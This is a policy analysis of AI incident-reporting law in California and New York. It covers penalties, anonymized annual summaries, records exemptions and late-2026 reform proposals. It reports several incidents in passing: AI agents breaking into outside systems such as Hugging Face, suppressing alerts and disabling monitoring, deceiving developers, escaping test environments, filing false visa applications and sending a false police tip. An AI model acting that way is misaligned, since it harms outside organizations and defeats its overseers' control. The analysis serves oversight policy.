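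The list of people to whom an employee can safely disclose information does not include outside evaluators. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been OpenAI's point of contact with METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the July intrusion. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an employee at another lab would probably conclude that talking to the attorney general is safer than talking to an evaluator.

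Evaluators can find things a company has missed, as the July investigation showed, but the company decides what they see and often what they can publish. SB 53 also doesn't require evaluators to report what they find to the state.

Victims have no such ties to the developer. The 100 organizations that OpenAI notified can complain to the attorney general or talk to reporters. But a company determined to hide an incident would not notify its victims, who might then never discover the intrusion or might not know that an AI model was responsible.

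The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the advocacy groups' case, relies on news reports that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall protecting Georgia vote counts. Each incident affected an outside institution that could talk to the press. An incident that stays on the developer's own computers is much harder for journalists to find.

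Cal OES might sometimes notice a missing incident report itself, if a developer's confidential summary of internal risks described an event the developer should have reported separately. New York's new enforcement unit will need similar sources, although DFS may also get reports from hacked banks.

### Whether a $1 million penalty deters

The maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for the companies most likely to face it. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, less than press reports estimated for OpenAI in 2025, takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. The expected penalty is smaller still, because the state may not discover a hidden incident. If a company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the expected fine for hiding an incident is at most $200,000. Reporting the incident could lead to an investigation whose legal fees alone would be far higher.

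Besides violating SB 53, a failure to report would be an unlawful business practice, for which the Unfair Competition Law allows a further penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts have considerable freedom in counting violations. If a company hid an incident and misled 100,000 Californians about its safety record, and a court counted each person as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million. A court could also order changes to the business. For a large developer, these possibilities and the loss of customers' trust are probably much stronger deterrents than SB 53's penalty.

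None of them has much effect on a borderline case. A developer has little to fear if its lawyers have written a plausible memo explaining why an event does not qualify, and the present definition makes such memos easy to write. Clearer reporting criteria would probably improve compliance more than a larger fine would.

### Lawsuits and voluntary disclosure

The most serious objection to Bonta's suit is that it may lead companies to disclose less. OpenAI published far more about the July intrusion than SB 53 could have required, and Bonta dismisses those publications as "self-serving". He also uses some of the company's disclosures against it. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research the following month showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other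 labs need to share findings like these, but their lawyers have probably noticed that OpenAI's were used against it in court.

There is only limited evidence for this objection so far. OpenAI published both findings and announced the 100 notices after Bonta had opened his investigation. But he had not yet sued, so OpenAI's behavior after the lawsuit will be a better test. The threat of litigation may already have made the company less forthcoming in its private answers to the state.

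Bonta would presumably reply that he is suing over unsafe testing, misleading assurances and withheld information, not over the decision to disclose. That reply is partly convincing, because if disclosure protected companies from liability, a developer could test recklessly and escape the consequences by publishing a candid report afterwards. Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose which incidents to describe, and Bonta says OpenAI still refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

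While disclosure is optional, there is still a real risk that companies will be less candid about incidents. A reporting duty that covered these incidents would remove much of that risk. The state could also bar incident reports from being used as evidence against the companies that filed them, and it could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. SB 53 does not include this protection.

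## The anonymized annual summaries: what they can say

In both California and New York, the agency that receives developers' incident reports must write a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. Neither state will publish the reports themselves. The summary requirement starts on 1 January 2027 for Cal OES in California and on 1 January 2028 for DIGIT in New York. Because few companies are covered and the reporting threshold is high, a summary may have only a handful of incidents to describe, which would make it hard to write one that is both informative and anonymous.

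### What each agency must produce

Cal OES's summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous summary. SB 53 does not define either term (see the section's text on Counsel Stack), so a one-line total or several pages of anonymized case studies would arguably comply. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit it from disclosing.

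A developer that redacts a published safety document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Cal OES does not have to do this when it leaves something out of the summary. If merely disclosing that an incident happened would endanger national security, Cal OES would have to omit the incident, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

New York's version has the same core content and exclusions, but DIGIT must also include any recommended changes to the RAISE Act, relevant developments, and other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. In the New York State Senate's text, "anonymized and aggregated" applies only to information about incidents DIGIT has reviewed. DIGIT could therefore discuss a publicly known event, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, by name in another part of its report if it used only public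 sources.

California's attorney general must produce a separate summary of the reports he reviews from employees protected by SB 53's whistleblower chapter. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* shows that he must also protect the employees' confidentiality. His summary could help readers interpret the one from Cal OES. If employees sent him four reports in a year when Cal OES counted no incidents, some employees may have disagreed with their companies about what was reportable, though they could also have been reporting other violations. New York has no equivalent summary.

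| | Cal OES | California attorney general | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Incidents it has reviewed | Employee reports he has reviewed | Incidents it has reviewed, other safety information, recommended changes to the law |
| Duty begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Recipients | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor | Governor and eight legislative leaders |
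| Must the agency post it online? | Yes, under a general state law | Yes, under the same law | The RAISE Act does not require it |

### Publication and filing

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general "publish" a single summary of incident and whistleblower reports, according to a committee analysis on California Compute (2025). The final law has each agency "transmit" its own summary to the Legislature and the governor. The change from "publish" to "transmit" matters little, because a state agency must post its reports to the Legislature on its own website and attach a summary of no more than one page (Public.Law, *Government Code section 9795*). Every legislator gets the one-page summary, but the full report goes only to members who ask for it.

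In New York, DIGIT must send its report to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both houses, and the chair and ranking member of each house's technology committee. The RAISE Act neither requires nor prohibits publishing the report. DFS will probably publish it, because a report that recommends changes to the law is more useful if the public can read it.

If DFS did not publish the annual report, a journalist might have trouble getting it under the state's public-records law. The act exempts from that law "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity", which, read literally, could include the annual report. The legislature probably meant only incident reports and internal-use risk summaries, since the surrounding text concerns those.

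Cal OES's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the Legislature's online tracker entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In August 2026, neither that entry nor Cal OES's own page, *Reports to the Legislature*, showed an SB 53 summary. A late summary would be easy to spot because the Legislative Counsel must maintain a public list of required reports with their due dates and filing dates (FindLaw, *California Code, Government Code*).

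### What the public-records exemptions leave

Public-records laws let anyone request documents from a government agency. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from these laws. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits with formal findings, and the bill includes them, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). New York exempts incident reports and, if a drafting error is disregarded, internal-use summaries. Its exemption still applies after DFS passes a report to another government body.

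A journalist who asked Cal OES for the report on the warehouse accident would therefore get nothing. But the exemptions cover the submitted reports, not everything the agencies know or do. She could still ask for:

- any record of how many reports Cal OES has received;
- its procedures for handling reports, and the materials it used to brief developers in 2026;
- the letters in which developers chose their own schedules for internal-use summaries;
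- budgets, contracts and staffing plans;
- in New York, the disclosure statements of registered developers.

An agency might refuse some of these requests under other exemptions, such as those for security information or trade secrets. Even if it granted all of them, she would learn how the reporting system works but little about any particular incident.

An injured worker might learn more from other sources. The exemptions do not stop a developer from publishing its own report, and a worker who sued could ask the court to order the developer to produce it. Her employer may also have had to report the accident to the state's workplace safety agency. So far, everything the public has learned about AI incidents has come from outside the state reporting systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, attributes these disclosures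 to independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents broke into, and government evaluators.

### Eight companies and a few reports

CalMatters (2025) suggested that Cal OES's first summary might show how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, although it would not name the models involved. That seems optimistic, since the summary's content depends on how many incidents companies report and how much Cal OES can write about them without identifying the companies.

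In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It added that other major labs would soon cross the threshold. Suppose eight companies are now covered and readers know which ones, even without an official register.

If the summary lists no incidents, it is not anonymous, because readers learn that none of the eight companies had a model involved in an incident that Cal OES reviewed and considered fit to publish.

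If a summary covering eight companies lists one incident, an outsider has eight candidates for the company that filed it. Each of the other seven companies can rule itself out, which leaves it with seven. Almost any detail narrows the list further. Suppose the entry describes a loss of control in the first quarter that injured one person, and a local newspaper ran a story in March about a warehouse machine that broke a worker's arm. A reader could match the two with some confidence. The match would also reveal that the developer accepted that it had lost control of its model, which the newspaper could not have known.

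Three incidents could be spread among eight companies in 120 ways, including cases where one company filed two or all three. Public knowledge quickly reduces that number. If the press has covered two events that fit the summary, and both companies reported them, the third entry must be an event that outsiders have never heard of. The existence of such an event is probably the most valuable thing the public could learn from a summary, even though the company would remain unidentified.

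Readers can also match a summary entry to the wrong incident. If Cal OES's first summary listed one case of deception during internal use in the third quarter of 2026, many people would assume it was the Hugging Face intrusion, even if the report came from another company whose incident never became public. OpenAI could deny having filed the report, but the company that did would have little reason to come forward. Anonymous summaries can therefore lead readers to suspect the companies that have been most open about their incidents.

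How easily readers can match an incident in a summary to a news story depends partly on which date the summary uses. Hoefer describes a false tip that a model being tested at Anthropic sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If such an event were reportable, it would have occurred in the third quarter, the report could arrive in the fourth, and Cal OES might review it the following year. Sorting incidents by review date would make them harder to match while still showing what kind of incident had occurred.

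Cal OES could also give less detail or combine several years. Here is how it might present three reports from 2027:

| Form of summary | Possible entry | What a reader learns | Risk of identifying a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case description | In March, a model running warehouse machines ignored its operator and a worker broke an arm | What happened and who was hurt | High if the press covered it |
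| Count by category | Loss of control: 1. Deception: 2 | Which kinds of incident occur | Moderate if only one known event fits |
| Yearly total | 3 incidents | Whether reports are becoming more common | Low |
| Three-year total | 7 incidents in 2027–2029 | Roughly how common reports are | Very low |

Combining years works poorly when a summary is due every year, because readers can subtract one total from the next. If Cal OES reported two incidents through 2026 and five through 2027, readers would know that three were from 2027. Cal OES might do better to publish only a total each year and add case descriptions every third year, when having more incidents would make each one harder to identify. But other developers could then wait up to three years to learn of a fault that their own models might share.

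Hoefer argues that a body of incident reports can show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. Yearly totals cannot show these patterns, and even detailed summaries might not, because developers do not have to describe causes or safeguards in their reports.

Comparisons between years will also be difficult if the definition of a critical safety incident changes. In September 2026, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) directed officials to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws and to consider widening the definition to include a range of loss-of-control events. If lawmakers widen it, a rise in the count from one to 20, for example, might reflect the new definition rather than more dangerous models.

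### Why a count of zero is ambiguous

A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell below the threshold, or that companies failed to report. The count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that each of the eight companies has at most one serious incident a year, independently of the others:

| Explanation | Chance that a company has a serious incident | Share of those that meet the threshold | Share of reportable incidents that companies report | Chance that a company files a report |
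|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few incidents | 10% | All | All | 10% |
| High threshold | 50% | One in five | All | 10% |
| Poor compliance | 20% | All | Half | 10% |

In every row, the chance that none of the eight files a report is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. Serious incidents are five times as common in the second row as in the first, yet the summaries would look the same. More years of data would not help, because all three explanations predict the same pattern of counts. To tell them apart, the state would need other information, such as an audit of developers' logs or a count of the events that companies considered and ruled out.

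A single year with no reports is also weak evidence that reports are rare. Even if each company had a 31 percent chance of filing in a given year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of them did. Five years with no reports would be about as unlikely if each company's annual chance of filing were about 7 percent.

Readers will at least have some context for 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, an announcement by the Governor of California on 18 November 2026, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Cal OES has already taken the view that the best known of them, the Hugging Face intrusion, did not meet the threshold. If the first summary lists no incidents, the high threshold will be at least part of the reason, and poor compliance could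 be another.

Cal OES could make a count of zero incidents more informative by also publishing how many reports it received, how many it judged to fall below the threshold, and how many large developers sent internal-use risk summaries. SB 53 neither requires nor prohibits these figures. They would also carry some risk of identifying developers. If Cal OES wrote that seven of eight developers had sent their risk summaries, reporters could call all eight to find out which one had not.

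### State records that name companies

California already publishes incident records that name the companies involved. Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles, including minor ones that only damage property. The department has posted hundreds of these reports online, with the company's name, the date, the place and a description of what happened. A business that must notify more than 500 Californians of a data breach must also send a sample of the notice to the attorney general, whose website lists the business by name.

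Naming was probably easier to accept in these cases because the companies had little anonymity to lose. A collision happens on a public street, where the other driver and often witnesses can see whose car it is. A breach notice is useless to customers unless it names the company that lost their data. The self-driving companies also need the department's permission to use public roads, so the state could make disclosure a condition of that permission.

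Some AI incidents resemble these cases. The injured warehouse worker and his employer already know what happened, and they may know whose model was running the machine. The case for anonymity is weaker there than when a model deceives its developer on the company's own computers, because outsiders might never find out about the deception. If the company expected its name to be published, it would have a stronger incentive to decide that the deception did not qualify as an incident.

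Security is a less convincing reason to withhold names. An account of how thieves copied a model's weights could help other thieves, so the state should leave out the method. But breach notices name companies without explaining how to repeat the attack, and a summary of AI incidents could do the same.

The number of reports also matters. One more minor collision among hundreds attracts little attention, but the only AI company named in a given year would get heavy press coverage, which developers have reason to fear. Yet anonymity is least reliable when there are few reports, so the present rules may fail to protect a company whose incident is already public while still denying readers official confirmation. One compromise would be to name a developer only when it has already disclosed the incident. SB 53 would probably need an amendment to allow this, since it calls for anonymized information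 without exceptions.

### Whether the summaries will be timely

Cal OES's record on other reports gives some reason for concern. After a declared disaster, it must write an after-action report on the emergency response and recovery. The California Assembly's *AB 2475* (2026), a floor analysis from May, states that 23 of these reports, by Cal OES's own count, were unfinished, some dating back to 2017.

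Not all of the 23 were necessarily late. Cal OES's *After-Action / Corrective Action Reporting* quotes the law as requiring a report "within 180 days after each declared disaster". Cal OES counts those 180 days from the end of the emergency declaration, which can stay open for years, sometimes for good reasons such as keeping access to federal money. The state had 52 open declarations when the analysis was written. Newsom had ended 18 others on 24 March, some for emergencies that began in 2015, so even by Cal OES's count, any missing reports on those became due around 20 September.

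This backlog is limited evidence about the AI summaries. A disaster report needs the cooperation of many state and local agencies and must cover years of recovery work. The AI summary draws on a few short reports that Cal OES already has, and it recurs every year whether or not an emergency is over. A closer comparison is the report on cybersecurity in local schools by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also runs the AI portal. Cal OES's page lists one under 2024 and another under 2025, so the center produces recurring reports, but the page does not show whether they were on time.

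When Cal OES faced an unclear deadline, it chose the reading that gave it more time. SB 53's deadline is also unclear. The law requires a summary "beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter". The Legislature's tracker lists that date as the due date, but Cal OES could argue that the duty only starts then and that any date in 2027 would meet it.

The summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a backlog of unreviewed incident reports need not delay it. Cal OES could file a summary on 1 January that counts one incident while three more reports awaited review, and SB 53 would not require it to mention them.

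## Proposals of late 2026 to widen California's reporting duty

Cal OES can summarize only the incidents that developers report, and SB 53 requires developers to report very few events. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI, Governor Newsom, the state's Government Operations Agency and the Carnegie Endowment each published ideas for getting more information to the state. As of early December, none of their proposals for new legal duties has become law.

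### OpenAI's request

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California in a LinkedIn post to amend SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposal would define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

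The word "could" makes the definition fairly broad, since a developer would not have to establish that a model took any data, but "and" narrows it. If a model knocked a hospital's website offline but could not reach private records, the event would probably not count, and neither would an escape that affected only the model's own developer.

Extending the law to unreleased models, which OpenAI emphasizes, would address only part of the problem. SB 53 already applies to models in internal use, and the July intrusion fell outside the law mainly because it did too little harm. This extension would matter more for a model partway through training, which may not yet have used the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier model.

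The request also concerns monitoring more than reporting. The terms that The Next Web quotes set no deadline, don't list what a report should contain and give Cal OES no new powers. A developer could find an intrusion and still have no duty to report it unless the Legislature also added this conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident. A monitoring duty would still stop companies from avoiding reports by not reading their test logs.

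OpenAI made the request in the last days of the Legislature's session. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still described California's definition as narrow and wrote that no breakout had clearly met it.

### Newsom's order and the November report

Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. Under the order, the agency is to advise on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition of a reportable incident, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". Legislators can use the second phrase to test a new definition by checking whether it covers the known incidents of 2026.

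The order asked whether amendments were feasible and likely to work, so the agency was free to advise against them. It did not change anyone's duties. The order does not mention a reporting deadline or the contents of a report, but two of its other requests would give outsiders much more access to developers' records. Independent verification organizations, expert bodies that the state would certify, would work inside large developers' labs and audit them periodically. They would also check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies have to file.

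An on-site auditor could ask to see logs without waiting for an incident report. But the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for these organizations, so they are unlikely to start work soon. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models, an idea from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

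The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's announcement, it recommends that the state "expand safety incident reporting" and require companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. The announcement's list of recommendations doesn't include the new reportable events or a deadline. If the agency kept to its instructions, the events should include losses of control like those of 2026.

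The power to order a shutdown would make fast reporting more important, because a report that arrives on the fifteenth day is of little use to an official deciding whether to switch off a model that is attacking someone now. But a shorter deadline would not have helped in July, when OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until six days after its agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face. The state would also need developers to monitor their models, which is a reason to combine the shutdown power with something like OpenAI's proposal. The power would be much weaker against a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

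Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which published Arnold and Llerena's analysis, praised the report as "tightly focused on the most important things" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### The Carnegie report and a more detailed alternative

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, is a guide to implementing laws like SB 53. In their summary, Ziosi and colleagues write that California's early choices, including how officials triage incident information by urgency and importance, will shape the state's management of AI risks for years. They also write that the state will need to ensure that companies report "sufficient information on serious incidents".

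That is a sensible aim, but a statute would have to define "serious". The present law already covers most cases in which people were hurt, but California needs a new definition if "serious" is to include an intrusion that did little damage.

Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES, so the agency has at least one employee who has thought about these questions in depth. Two other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to file the reports.

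The September policy brief from GovAI is more specific about what companies should disclose and who could request more information. It would require developers to report near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives a working definition of a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make an agent's actions easier to trace to their source, and plan how to fix what failed. Someone would then check that they had carried out the plan. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would be investigated independently, which neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's voluntary arrangement guarantees.

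California legislators looking for a ready-made definition could start with October's voluntary federal guidance. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set up to limit its task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the agent misbehaved mainly because an attacker fed it malicious instructions. Although the definition is broad, a company could apply it without first deciding whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

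### Testing the proposals on known incidents

By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, one more than it had described to the Assembly in August. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt at concealment.

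CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model also got into another company's systems during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google disclosed the break-ins to the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

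The table applies the present law and each proposal to these events. It also includes the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live government website, because they involved a loss of control without a break-in.

| Rule | Anthropic's four intrusions | Anthropic's visa applications | Meta's intrusion | Google's three intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 now | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
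| OpenAI's request, if the conduct became reportable | Yes, for frontier models | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Newsom's order | Yes, for frontier models | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Government Operations Agency's report, if it follows the order | Yes, for frontier models | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Carnegie's "serious incidents" | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| GovAI's incidents and near misses | Yes, for frontier models | Probably | Yes | Yes |

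Anthropic's intrusions are not reportable under the present law because they caused no known injury and the company found no concealment. An incident without harm is reportable only if it falls in the deception category, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the same point. It is less certain whether the Meta and Google incidents are reportable, because a log review might reveal deception that the companies have not made public.

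The visa applications show how narrow OpenAI's wording is. The model used a public form, and Hoefer reports that the State Department said its systems were never compromised. No third party's security controls failed, but the model left its practice environment and filed false paperwork with the government. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident under the federal guidance. A state agency would have good reason to want a report, because an error that seems harmless at 20 applications would not be at 20,000.

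In Google's case, an outside lab was running the test and may have seen the intrusions first. SB 53's deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so if California widens the definition, it should also require evaluators either to tell the developer promptly or to report to the state themselves.

Fischer and Presta give another example of delay. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of the company's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. California could require companies to do this by making both a short first notice and a later update compulsory.

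### What Cal OES can do without a new law

Cal OES can improve its reporting form without waiting for the Legislature. It could add optional questions about how a company discovered an incident, whether other models have the same fault and whether the victims know. It could also publish examples of how it interprets "discovering" and "deceptive techniques". The examples would not bind a court, but a developer's lawyers would have to explain why they disagreed with them. The agency could also write and publish its triage criteria.

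California could also invite developers to report intrusions and near misses voluntarily. One obstacle is that SB 53's public-records exemption was written for reports of critical safety incidents, so a company that reported a lesser event could not be sure its report would be exempt. Protections for trade secrets or security information might still apply.

Only the Legislature can:

- make new kinds of event reportable;
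- shorten the 15-day deadline or require updates;
- compel developers to answer questions or preserve logs;
- order independent investigations;
- give a state official the power to shut down a model.

Cal OES cannot fill these gaps by rule because the law, as published on Counsel Stack, lets it designate equivalent or stricter federal standards but not write its own. New York's DIGIT can consider new reporting requirements by rule, so it may be able to act sooner.

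### The Department of Technology's yearly review

The Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations on which models and developers SB 53 should cover by 1 January 2027. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the recommendations are meant to keep the law responsive to technological advances. The department must consider comparable federal and international thresholds and consult academics, companies and the open-source community. It should also prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. The recommendations will change the law only if the Legislature acts on them.

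Most of the autumn's proposals address which events must be reported rather than which developers must report them, but California needs to consider both together. One of the models in Anthropic's cases was below the computing threshold, so widening only the definition of an incident would not make that intrusion reportable. Lowering only the threshold would not make it reportable either if an intrusion still had to injure somebody.

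The case for lowering the threshold is fairly strong. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting too. They find the OpenAI incident less concerning than a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a self-spreading computer worm. In a finding in SB 53, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

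However, a much lower threshold would cover many more developers, some of whom could not monitor their models well. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it where its developer cannot monitor it. For these models, the state would probably learn more from victims and security researchers than from a reporting duty on developers.

The department may also want to review the $500 million revenue test. The California Report of June 2025 warned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its headcount, because they might miss important companies. It described training compute as possibly the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Revenue is also a characteristic of the developer, and in SB 53 it determines who can be penalized for not reporting.

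### How many reports to expect

The Governor's announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents, which is too vague for planning. The companies' disclosures allow a rough estimate of how many reports a wider duty would produce, again assuming the law covers eight developers.

| What developers must report | Basis for the estimate | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions into outside systems, with one report per event | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed about six events, or two each | About 16 |
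| The same intrusions, with one report per organization affected | OpenAI alone notified 100 organizations | Probably about 100 or more |
| All losses of control, including inside the company | More than 80 at OpenAI, and 20 to 80 at each of the other seven | About 220 to 640 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Some of OpenAI's 100 notices concerned disruption rather than intrusion, and its 80 losses of control may not all have happened within a year. Companies have found many of their incidents by searching old logs, so the first year could bring unusually many reports. Better containment should reduce the number of incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues expect them to become more frequent as models improve. Near misses might add thousands of reports, depending on how a statute defined them.

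The two positions that the Governor had proposed for Cal OES could handle the lowest estimate of the workload. If an analyst spent 80 hours on each of 16 reports and 40 hours on each of the 32 quarterly risk summaries that eight companies would send, the total would be 2,560 hours, or about a year's work for one and a half people at 1,700 hours each.

With 640 reports, the agency would have to be selective. Reading every report for four hours would take 2,560 hours, and spending 80 hours on each of the most important tenth would take another 5,120. Adding the risk summaries and a year-long investigation by one person brings the total to about 10,700 hours a year, the work of just over six people. At the cost per position in the Governor's request, six people would cost about $1.9 million a year. This is more than Cal OES was due to get, but it is a small sum for the state. It is also slightly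 less than the Department of Justice requested for its own work under SB 53.

Cal OES may find it harder to recruit the right people than to pay them. It has cybersecurity staff who can assess a break-in, but it would also need at least one or two people who have tested frontier models and can tell from a transcript whether an agent deceived its developer or made a mistake. Biologists and chemists could work on call, since reports that need them should be rare.

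Triage rules would let a small team concentrate on urgent cases. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies three conditions that together justify escalating an event before it causes harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. If a developer discovered that its model had given a stranger serious help with a biological weapon, the case would meet all three conditions, including the last, because the developer cannot see what the stranger does next. Officials should read that report within the hour. Google's intrusions, reported weeks after they ended, could wait for an analyst to compare them with similar cases.

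### Objections and answers

Critics of OpenAI's request focus on its cost to competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, said the extra staff and monitoring technology could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI has described its own new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned Newsom in a public letter that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often cannot.

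The objection is stronger against monitoring than against reporting. A short report takes a company almost no work once it knows what happened, whereas continuous monitoring during training takes engineers and computing power. But any company that can afford more than 10^26 operations has already spent a great deal on computing, and few start-ups will reach that scale. The objection is more serious for the Government Operations Agency's proposal to set baseline standards for all AI companies. If those standards included reporting, the state should probably keep the requirements for small developers very simple. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both favor OpenAI and be necessary.

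Some people also doubt OpenAI's motives. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", according to The Next Web. He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. The proposal could be good even if OpenAI made it out of self-interest, and it would have applied to OpenAI's own conduct in July.

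The broadest definitions could lead to over-reporting, a risk the California Report had warned about. If two people had to read 640 reports, they might well miss an important one. The Legislature could avoid this by requiring companies to promptly report intrusions into outside systems and to submit only a quarterly count of failures that stayed inside the company. The count would still show officials whether such failures were increasing.

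A wider reporting duty could also discourage companies from testing their models rigorously. Exempting alarming test scores would limit this effect, but companies could still choose easier tests. Preventing that would require minimum testing standards, such as the independent testing that the Government Operations Agency recommends.

Hoefer adds that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a candid report against the developer that filed it. Bonta's lawsuit has already made that risk real for developers. To reduce that risk, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and frankly.

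### The change of governor

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide what happens to most of these proposals. Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation. In response to the November report, he said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America. In his campaign's AI plan, published on Xavier Becerra 2026, he promises firm guardrails against harms that could arise when AI "operates beyond human oversight". This promise would be consistent with a wider definition of loss of control, although he does not mention incident reporting in that passage. He also promises to consult industry without letting it capture the process, and the trade groups that helped to narrow SB 53 in 2025 will presumably take part.

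Becerra will also inherit Newsom's executive order, since such orders normally stay in force until a governor withdraws them. The deadlines for the verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors fall in May and December 2027. Becerra could continue that work without the Legislature, but he could not change SB 53's definition of an incident by executive order.

When a new law takes effect depends on how legislators pass it. An ordinary bill from the 2027 session would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after New York's reporting duty begins. An urgency bill could take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Laws from a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends, so California could have a wider reporting duty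 by the middle of 2027 if lawmakers agreed on one early in the year.

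## Sharing reports with other states and the federal government

In the earlier example of the stolen model, the developer in San Francisco reported to Cal OES and DFS, but the technician who suffered burns worked in Ohio, which would have received no report. Only California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Officials elsewhere depend on one of those three states, or on the developer, to tell them about an incident.

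### Who may receive a report

SB 53 lets Cal OES or the attorney general send developers' incident reports, and reports that employees make under the whistleblower chapter, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The office sending a report must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

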